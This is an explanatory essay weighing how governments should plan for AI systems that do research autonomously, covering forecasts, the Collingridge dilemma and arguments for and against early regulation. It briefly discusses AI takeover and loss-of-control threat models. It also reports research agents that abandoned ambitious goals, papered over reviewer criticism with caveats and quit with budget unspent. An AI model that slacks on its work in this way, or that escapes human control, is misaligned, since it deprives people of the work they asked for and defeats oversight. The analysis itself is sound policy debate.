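# Planning policy under uncertainty about the arrival of highly capable AI researchers

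## What the scenario is and why it is hard to plan for

In this debate, an AI researcher is an AI system that carries out research from question to result without step-by-step human direction. Several companies are trying to build one. Some of their leaders expect to succeed within a few years and then to run such systems in very large numbers, which would add an enormous amount of expert labour to science and to the development of AI itself. Others who study the subject expect a slower and more ordinary change. Governments have to decide on safety rules, research funding, taxes and employment policy before anyone knows which group is right.

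### The "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an influential description of the scenario in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defined what he called "powerful AI" and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The system he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult codebases from scratch. It has all the interfaces available to a person working remotely, including video, mouse and keyboard. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It can complete tasks it is given that take hours, days or weeks, working on its own as a capable employee would and asking for clarification where necessary. The computing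 resources used to train it can then run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated problems or collaborate on one.

The number and speed of AI researchers matter as much as their ability. A human researcher needs two decades or more of education, whereas a trained model is a set of files that its owner can immediately copy onto any suitable computers available. Every copy starts with everything the original learned. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as ten million people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider how a national security adviser should view it. The supply of top experts has always grown slowly, so no government has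 had to plan for a sudden jump in it.

The speed figure is based on what models could do in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. Amodei acknowledges that other parts of research are slower, since cells grow at their own pace, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and clinical trials take years. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. His essay is about the five to ten years after the system appears.

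Amodei runs a company that hopes to build and sell this technology, so his expectation that it will come soon needs independent support. The definition is useful whether or not he is right about the timing, because it is specific enough to reason from. Economists did this at a Stanford conference in September 2025, where the organisers asked participants to assume that a technology of this kind exists and work out what would follow in their own fields. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe the change as a move from an economy where human intelligence is the bottleneck to one where intelligence is "easily reproducible and abundant". They acknowledge significant uncertainty about whether and when this will happen.

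### Other names for advanced AI

Amodei avoids the more common term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he finds imprecise. AGI usually means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight related definitions. Some compare AI with a typical worker, while others compare it with the best human professionals, which is closer to Amodei's standard.

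Transformative AI means AI whose economic effect is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Some writers use the phrase only for the stage at which AI does all or nearly all of that work, and the difference matters because AI already does some of it. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the best ones give probabilities for a range of years instead of a single year.

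A timeline means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. In a 2023 survey of computer scientists who work on AI, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly identical. Sarma and colleagues think part of the 69-year gap arises because full automation requires employers to use the machines as well as engineers to build them. Different wordings of the same question can also move the answers by ten to fifteen years, which is a reason to treat any single date with care.

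### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasts often fail to distinguish three events that can happen years apart. In Sarma and colleagues' scheme, a capability exists once some AI system has it. This will most likely happen inside the company that developed the system, where outsiders may be unable to confirm it. Deployment comes when widely used products and ordinary work incorporate the capability. Societal transformation begins when its effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between states become measurable on a large scale. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

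The electrification of American factories shows how many years can separate the three. Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) estimated that it took roughly another two decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. The economic effect came only in that last decade. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, had grown by less than 1 per cent a year in American manufacturing for some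 three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year.

The delay was largely due to factory buildings. A steam-powered factory ran its machines off one long drive shaft, and an owner who only swapped the steam engine for an electric motor often saved less than expected. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of production, in light single-storey buildings. This required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. David and Wright also attribute the timing of the productivity surge partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour more expensive and changed how firms hired and kept workers.

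People disagree about how well this carries over to AI. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI system might even help to install itself by working out how an office or laboratory should reorganise around it, which an electric motor could not do. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory, and there is already one clear example of AI gaining a capability without much social change. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that "not much about the world changed" when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to hold a conversation as a person would, even though people had talked about that milestone for decades.

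Different policies are needed at different stages. A system that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as it exists, so the timing of safety and security measures has to depend on what systems can do. Employment policy can wait for evidence from the labour market, so governments have more time to observe and adjust. A government that asks only when AGI will arrive cannot tell which departments need to act first.

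### Slow institutions and an unknown date

A legislature can take years to pass a law, and an agency then needs more time to hire staff, write rules and learn to apply them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), complains that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses in the time Congress can take to act. Existing institutions are also slow. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and a sudden surge of candidates from AI-driven research could overload it.

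Slowness would be manageable if the date were known, because a government that knew it had until 2045 could start in time. But Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into groups whose expected dates for AGI range from the late 2020s to the 2050s or later. Suppose a new agency needs five years to become effective. A government that starts now will be about three years late if AI researchers arrive in 2028, but if they arrive in 2055, it will have spent more than two decades paying for an agency designed for a different kind of AI.

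Further study may not narrow that range soon. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. They also disagree about policy. In wargames in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they used and the lead time they believed they had. The RAND report that makes these points synthesises other people's forecasts, so it is useful as a survey of opinion, and it endorses no date. Language models drafted most of its text under the direction of human researchers, who checked it.

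Planning would be hard even if the arrival date were known, because of a problem older than AI. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that societies face a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, when control is easy, too little is known about the harm a technology may do to justify the effort. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). A technology's effects depend on how people use it, so they stay hidden until many people do. By then firms have invested in it, workers and customers have arranged their lives around it, and all of them have reasons to resist a change.

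Anthropic's record illustrates the first half. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, the company thought AI might one day help produce biological weapons, but it could not tell what form the risk would take or how to test for it. It feared that detailed rules would create pointless work and miss the real danger, so it instead supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation and worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

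Regulators have often been able to control new technologies, although the dilemma, taken literally, would make this impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds the tension between knowledge and control real but often manageable. Regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm by a familiar route. For example, chemists know what the waste from a new industrial process will do in a river, even if the process is unlike any before it. Regulators have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers could build in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment.

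AI researchers fit these cases poorly. The article lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hard cases, and the ability to do research in most fields is about as expansive as a capability can be. Successful regulation of pollution also took time. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, which worked because the damage built up gradually and much of it was reversible. If many capable AI researchers became available over a short period, countries might not get a second attempt.

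Collingridge advised governments to keep several technical options open, to prefer decisions they can correct later, and to be wary of depending on a few very large installations with specialised, expensive equipment. The last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with an AI industry that trains its best models in giant datacentres.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems already meet part of Amodei's definition, since they have proved famous open theorems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*'s *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its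 own work* that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for every human day. In the same week, OpenAI's chief scientist said he hoped the industry would slow down. The intern still needs someone to set and define its tasks, but OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Three positions and the questions that divide them

Advice to governments falls into three broad positions. The first is to organise policy around a rapid arrival. Amodei takes this view in his 2026 essay, arguing that the "country of geniuses" is likely to follow if present trends continue for only a year or two longer. The second position rejects this approach. Some of its supporters doubt that present methods can lead to AGI. Others accept that laboratories may advance quickly but expect companies, regulators and the public to absorb the results slowly, so that governments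 can respond to effects as they see them. The third position is to prepare for several futures at once. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. A ministry plans for a war over Taiwan because the event is plausible and would be grave, without first settling how likely it is.

Five questions divide these positions. The first is how soon AI researchers will arrive. An early date strengthens the case for urgency but does not settle it, because the systems might arrive soon and still change little for a decade. The case also depends on how much they would speed up science, given that much research consists of waiting for experiments, and on how faster research would affect growth and jobs.

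The fourth question is whether acting too early or too late would do more harm. Two governments with the same forecast can reasonably disagree about this. One that fears an irreversible disaster will prepare even if it thinks an early arrival is unlikely, while one that worries more about stifling a useful technology will want stronger evidence first. The last question is who would receive the benefits. If AI takes over much of the work people are now paid to do, an economy could grow very fast while most of the gains go to the owners of the machines. A government that had planned only for the date of arrival would have no means ready for sharing those gains.

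## The case for organising policy around a rapid arrival

People who want governments to plan around a rapid arrival think the chance of one is high enough, and governments slow enough, that waiting for proof would be a serious mistake. Few of them claim to know that it is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the case at greatest length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems overtake human researchers and then keep improving quickly, partly by doing AI research themselves.

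The argument has four premises: rapid arrival has a substantial probability; its effects would be very large and partly irreversible; useful preparation takes longer than the warning period will last; and people cannot leave all of the work to later, more capable AI systems. Critics dispute each premise, and some of the best objections come from people who accept most of the argument.

### How likely a rapid arrival has to be

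Amodei relies on scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI systems to become predictably more capable as developers use more computing power. He says more than a decade of evidence supports these laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a looser forecast. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, and could quite possibly start in the next ten years. Part of their evidence is that the length of the machine-learning tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, then within three to six years of March 2025 AI would be able to do many tasks that take a human expert a month. The trend has not stalled since then, as OpenAI's research intern now handles some tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

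There are also reasons to doubt a rapid arrival. The tasks used to test AI are self-contained and return quick results, whereas a researcher has to choose between lines of inquiry, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. Training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before electricity supply and other limits stop that growth, probably within a decade. If AI cannot do research by then, further progress will depend mainly on better algorithms, which nobody can reliably predict.

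Andrew McAfee accepts that AI will probably become radically more powerful, but writes in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026) that he does not expect it to transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030.

Supporters of early planning can grant much of this, because their premise requires only a substantial chance of rapid arrival. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation with home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. But the premise doesn't settle which preparations are worthwhile. People insure their houses against unlikely fires because the premium is small. Similarly, a policy with small downsides may be worth adopting if the chance of rapid arrival is one in ten, while one that holds back a useful industry is justified only if the chance is higher or the potential harm is much greater.

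### Large effects that are hard to undo

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that he and his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day.

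In the example, technology speeds up but people do not, so officials would have to make a century's worth of decisions with a tenth of the time to learn, argue and correct mistakes.

The two authors call the most important of these decisions grand challenges, meaning developments "whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life". One example is an automated army. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order or change sides. If drones and robots obeyed him without question, he would no longer need those people's consent, and his regime could last a very long time. Engineered diseases are another, since cheaper gene synthesis and expert advice from AI would let more people make a pathogen that spreads fast and resists treatment. A more distant example is the race for resources in space, where the first country or company to build industry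 beyond Earth could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance. Some grand challenges are opportunities, such as using AI to check facts or to find agreements that rival states would both prefer.

These cases are urgent because the harm is hard or impossible to reverse. A government can still compensate displaced workers late, although the delay hurts them. It cannot bring back people killed in an epidemic, and a group that has seized a state is unlikely to give it up. Amodei thinks extreme inequality might also be hard to undo if AI produces very fast growth and the proceeds go to a few people.

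Critics reply that no economic effect on this scale is visible yet. In *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) points out that American employment rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about where they were before ChatGPT. He also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but hospitals then hired more of them at higher pay. But according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, a Federal Reserve Board study found roughly 500,000 fewer American programming jobs than expected over three years, although the researchers warn against treating the figure as a count of jobs lost.

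These numbers describe an economy in which people use AI as a tool. The premise is about AI that does the whole job, so the numbers neither refute nor support it. Anyone who expects mass displacement of workers has to argue from what future systems will be able to do. The case is stronger for security. Smith himself agrees that AI is a very severe security threat that governments must act on, and doubts only that they need to act on the economy.

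### Less warning than preparation needs

A treaty or a new institution can take years to negotiate, and more capable AI might not speed this up much, because the parties still have to persuade one another. Political terms also last years, so the officials in office when AI researchers arrive may already be in office when the first clear signs appear. They will make important decisions based on whatever they have had time to learn.

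In the United States, the process can be slow even when the public is in favour. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and several Republican senators also want action. Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto the bill, and Congress would then need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Narrower measures, such as better protection for companies' models against theft, could pass sooner.

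Opponents of early action say that a government that moves before it understands a technology will probably do the wrong thing. In Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the economist John Cochrane is glad that no policymaker tried to steer the steam engine, and believes that the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. McAfee objects to what he calls upstream governance, meaning building rules and institutions for harms that may never appear or that existing law may be able to handle. He wants governments to build the ability to respond quickly.

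Amodei acted on this objection for several years. He says that whenever Anthropic wrote a fixed list of requirements for future models into its voluntary safety policy, items that mattered very little could take 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were missing. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's own policy. So from 2023 to 2025 Anthropic asked for transparency laws instead, along with export controls on chips and better data on AI's effects on work. It helped to pass transparency laws in California and New York, and another in Illinois in early 2026. The plan was for lawmakers to use the test results and incident reports that developers had to disclose to decide which risks to regulate, once those risks became clearer.

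Amodei changed his mind in 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models. It found thousands of serious security flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Banks, infrastructure and national security were now at risk, and lawmakers had something specific to write rules against. Amodei expects biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps AI systems acting outside human control not long after.

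Both sides can cite this history. Clear evidence arrived before a catastrophe, as people who prefer to wait had hoped, but governments had few of the testers or legal powers they needed to act on it. McAfee's alternative has the same problem, because an agency that can respond quickly needs expert staff, access to the companies' models and some authority, all of which take more than a few weeks to put in place. He and Amodei therefore agree on more than their language suggests, but they disagree about whether to write the rules in advance as well.

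### Work that cannot wait for better AI

One objection, from people who expect AI to become enormously capable, is that the only useful work today is on alignment, which means making AI reliably do what people intend. Suppose developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. If its goals conflict with human interests, it will take control, and no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems.

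MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that work on some problems can wait. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, expanding the manual search today will help only until then. They expect nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping people's preferences to arrive late in an intelligence explosion, so they think it is enough for a few specialists to work on them for now.

A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company, and would then control the more capable systems that everyone else was counting on. Early decisions can also last for decades. The most recent significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments may soon negotiate another.

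Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China could promise now that whichever of them does so will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of getting everything and an 80% chance of getting nothing can expect 20% of the total on average, the same as a guaranteed 20% share. It should still prefer the guarantee if each additional share is worth less to it than the one before, which is plausible when a fifth of the total would already make all its citizens rich. Once a country has built superintelligence first, it no longer has this reason to sign.

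The weakness in this example is enforcement. A promise made before the race binds the winner only if something can still force the winner to keep it afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible, and suggest that AI could help. In that case, the agreement would depend partly on better AI, even though the example was supposed to show why governments cannot wait for it.

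Their sorting also depends on the order in which abilities appear. Preparing against a power grab is urgent if AI can help stage a coup before it can help prevent one. They say only that this order is possible. They are more confident that a human power grab would come before a takeover by AI itself, because AI systems would have an easier task helping willing people who already held some power. Since they cannot foresee which challenges will matter most, they favour measures that would be useful in many futures.

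### What supporters would do now

Many of those measures would simply improve government. Civil servants who handle sensitive material in the United States and Britain often cannot use the best publicly available AI models, so MacAskill and Moorhouse propose changing the procurement rules and beginning to train staff. They also propose paying more for technical experts and developing AI tools for forecasting and checking arguments. They want developers to settle in advance how AI systems should behave in a crisis, such as when a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. They would also spread datacentres and the chip supply chain across several democracies to make it harder for any one group to take control.

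They also propose agreeing in advance on a trigger for an emergency response, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, if every advance looks modest when it comes, officials may never find a moment that seems to justify one.

The paper says that much of this preparation would cost little if the intelligence explosion never came. That is believable for training civil servants or studying space law. It is less believable for moving datacentres between countries, or for requiring companies to test models before release, which the paper suggests partly because testing could slow the most rapid period of progress.

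Amodei's programme covers five areas. On public safety, he wants to treat the most capable models much like aircraft, with independent testers examining them before governments decide whether to block those that fail. The tests would cover help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, loss of human control, and the ability to automate research in ways that worsen those three dangers. The framework that Amodei's company published with the essay would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

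For the economy, he proposes better statistics on job losses, incentives for employers to keep their staff, and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would add long-term income support, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. On science, he worries most that regulators will delay useful discoveries. Drug agencies could decide now what evidence they would need to accept an AI simulation in place of some animal tests, then adopt the method as soon as it works.

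The fourth area is the power of the state over its citizens. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, stop agencies from buying in bulk personal data that they would otherwise need legal authority to collect, and give anyone facing government action the right to AI as capable as the government's. Abroad, he wants a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries.

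Only some of this depends on a rapid arrival. The testing rules address abilities that models already have or seem close to having, and Amodei writes of anything stricter, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." Limits on buying personal data would be useful at any speed of progress. Income support for a large part of the workforce makes sense only if AI replaces labour on a large scale, which is why he makes it conditional.

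Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. The rules would bind its rivals as well as the company itself, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their own plans at about the same time. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes the three sets of proposals as institutions "pre-designed by the regulated". Legislators who think the substance is sound could still ask someone else to draft the rules.

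### Support from economists, and its limits

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". Its signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They say it could bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. The last sentence, the only one without a "may" or a "could", calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these effects and to build the institutions needed to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

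Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It lists 16 Nobel laureates among more than 200 initial signatories, and Axios counted almost 2,000 names two days later. The signatories included Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson on the right, and senior staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Korinek, who was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, summarised the argument about warning time: "waiting for certainty means arriving too late."

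The signature of Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, attracted particular notice. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, he had been the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity. He had recently become more worried about near-term disruption. Smith quotes him as saying that he could not have signed the first version, that he helped to revise it, and that he agreed most with the ending, which was about steering AI. Acemoglu thinks the pursuit of AGI is in practice a plan to remove people from meaningful work, and he wants companies to build tools that make workers more useful.

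Acemoglu has not adopted the rapid-arrival forecast. In October 2026 he was still arguing that most companies had gained little productivity from AI, as ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) reports. The same month, in a debate reproduced in Gans's *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), he suggested that AI laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". His signature on the statement is evidence that someone can favour early action without expecting a country of geniuses, but it is not evidence that one will arrive.

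Most of the criticism was about the broad wording that had brought so many people together. Smith refused to sign because the text contains no policy, and he feared that the organisers would later attach his name to one he disliked. He also thinks steering AI is close to impossible, since inventors rarely know whether a general-purpose technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Unger and Narayanan partly answer this objection in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, which proposes research on AI designed to work within human teams. They believe computer scientists neglect this research because of commercial incentives and the habits of their field. It would give companies more designs to choose from without requiring a committee to predict the effect of each one, although the effects on employment would remain hard to foresee.

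Görgen finds three other things missing. The signatories give no one a specific duty, even though some of them work for the companies driving the change. They write of "our economy" as if every country would share the gains, but poorer countries may lose service jobs while the profits go to a few firms in two countries. Most of the signatories come from American and European institutions, although that week China was about to open a large AI conference and launch an international organisation for AI governance with 28 other countries.

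### Prepare, regulate or delay

People who accept all four premises still disagree about what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mainly on preparation, while Amodei now puts binding regulation first. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, argues in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths to it is safe. He favours a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China.

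MacAskill opposes an immediate worldwide halt, the most drastic form of delay. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the risk of an AI takeover at something like 1% to 40% and recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which many technical and political measures each help a little. He cares more about how people govern an intelligence explosion than about when it happens. He leans slightly towards faster AI progress at present, because an earlier start could spread the change over more years and give society longer to react, but he wants to slow the explosion itself. *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes that the United States pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses an agreed threshold, and use the month to call an international convention.

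A supporter of a halt asked how small measures could ever add up to a delay of decades or to an AI that does not kill everyone. The answer depends on how hard alignment is. If researchers can solve it in the time available, especially with help from AI, then many partial measures may be enough and a halt would give up large benefits. If they cannot, only more time will help, and preparing for space law or job losses is irrelevant.

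The remedies can also conflict. A single international project to build advanced AI would reduce the pressure on competing companies to cut corners on safety, and would be easier to slow down. But it would also put the world's most powerful technology in one place, which MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent by spreading datacentres and access across several countries.

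## The case against organising policy around a rapid arrival

People who oppose planning around a rapid arrival make three claims, and many make more than one. The first is that highly capable AI researchers are unlikely to appear soon. The second is that governments should not base policy on a forecast of rapid arrival, even if such systems may well appear soon. The third is that particular measures proposed for that scenario, such as licences for advanced models, are bad policy whenever the systems arrive. Evidence against one claim may not weaken the others. If a company built an automated researcher tomorrow, that would disprove the first claim, but it would not show that licensing works.

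Lee (2026), in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, doubts that highly capable AI researchers will arrive soon. Human scientists keep learning as they work, and much of what they learn from an experiment is intuition they can't put into words. A language model learns this way only during training. Afterwards its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed, and it has to hold new observations in a limited working memory. Lee thinks fixing this will require at least an overhaul of today's agents, and perhaps a new kind of model. AI has nevertheless proved famous open conjectures, so the limitation has not prevented original work in mathematics. It may matter more in biology or engineering, where researchers depend on experiments.

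The most influential argument on this side depends much less on what AI cannot do.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay comparing AI with electricity and the internet. The essay describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and by the same route as earlier general-purpose technologies.

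Their forecast depends on a distinction between methods, products and adoption. A new method, such as the large language model, makes AI more capable. Developers then have to turn the method into useful products, and people and firms have to decide to use them and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

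Product development is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero took a few hours to become better at chess than any human because it could play against itself as often as its developers liked. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: better software lets a car drive in harder conditions, which provides better data. That loop has taken more than two decades because developers could not safely make each round of driving much larger than the last. In other industries, the necessary knowledge is often unwritten and differs between firms, so developers may have to repeat the process at each firm.

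Adoption is slow for similar reasons. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, including in criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Even where safety is not a concern, people need time to change their habits, as factory owners did with electric motors.

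AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes almost every step of this argument, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The comparison with electricity is also weaker for the systems in Amodei's scenario, since they might help install themselves. If they learned as well as a capable new employee, a firm might have to change much less to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted much of this point.

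### An agreement with the other side

*AI 2027*, also published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. That November, the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It uses "strong AGI" to mean systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, which is close to a country of geniuses. Both groups agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

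The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can build a country of geniuses soon, and less about what it would do. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think a laboratory could build one by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think such abilities can develop only through long practice in the real world, which limits how quickly they can emerge. "AI as Normal Technology" is therefore less reassuring than its title suggests. A government cannot use it to argue that a country of geniuses would be manageable, because Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would have failed if one existed.

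The statement also includes forecasts shared by everyone who signed it. They expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that people would still do most jobs early that year. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight through an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but expected that it would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

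The statement came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor and an *AI 2027* author looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. Both groups predicted a calm labour market in 2026, so that outcome is little help in judging which group is right.

They also agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, that governments should hire technical experts, and that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, too. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt one will happen, but agree that rapid progress inside a company would be dangerous if outsiders could not see it.

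### What the results of 2026 put under strain

The forecast about scientific discovery is the weakest, because AI systems have already produced important new mathematics, more than two years before the date in the statement. The signatories could reasonably answer that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof, whereas most science involves slow experiments and uncertain results. However, the original forecast did not make this distinction.

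The same statement said that until strong AGI arrived, AI would mostly be a tool that could not work on its own for long periods. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, objected that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, and that nobody had checked whether the agents copied existing programs. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task without getting stuck.

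Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of difficult coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to the work. "Nowhere close" now looks too strong, although the same figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would take over research gradually, one part at a time.

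Their best evidence that something important is still missing comes from an experiment with whole research projects. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Kirgis and colleagues then gave the questions to leading AI agents, with six days to work and thousands of dollars to spend on computing. The researchers who had supplied the questions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation.

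The agents' logs showed where the work had gone wrong. The agents had some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious goals, and they never fundamentally changed course again. When an automated reviewer pointed out a weakness, they added a caveat instead of trying something new. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent.

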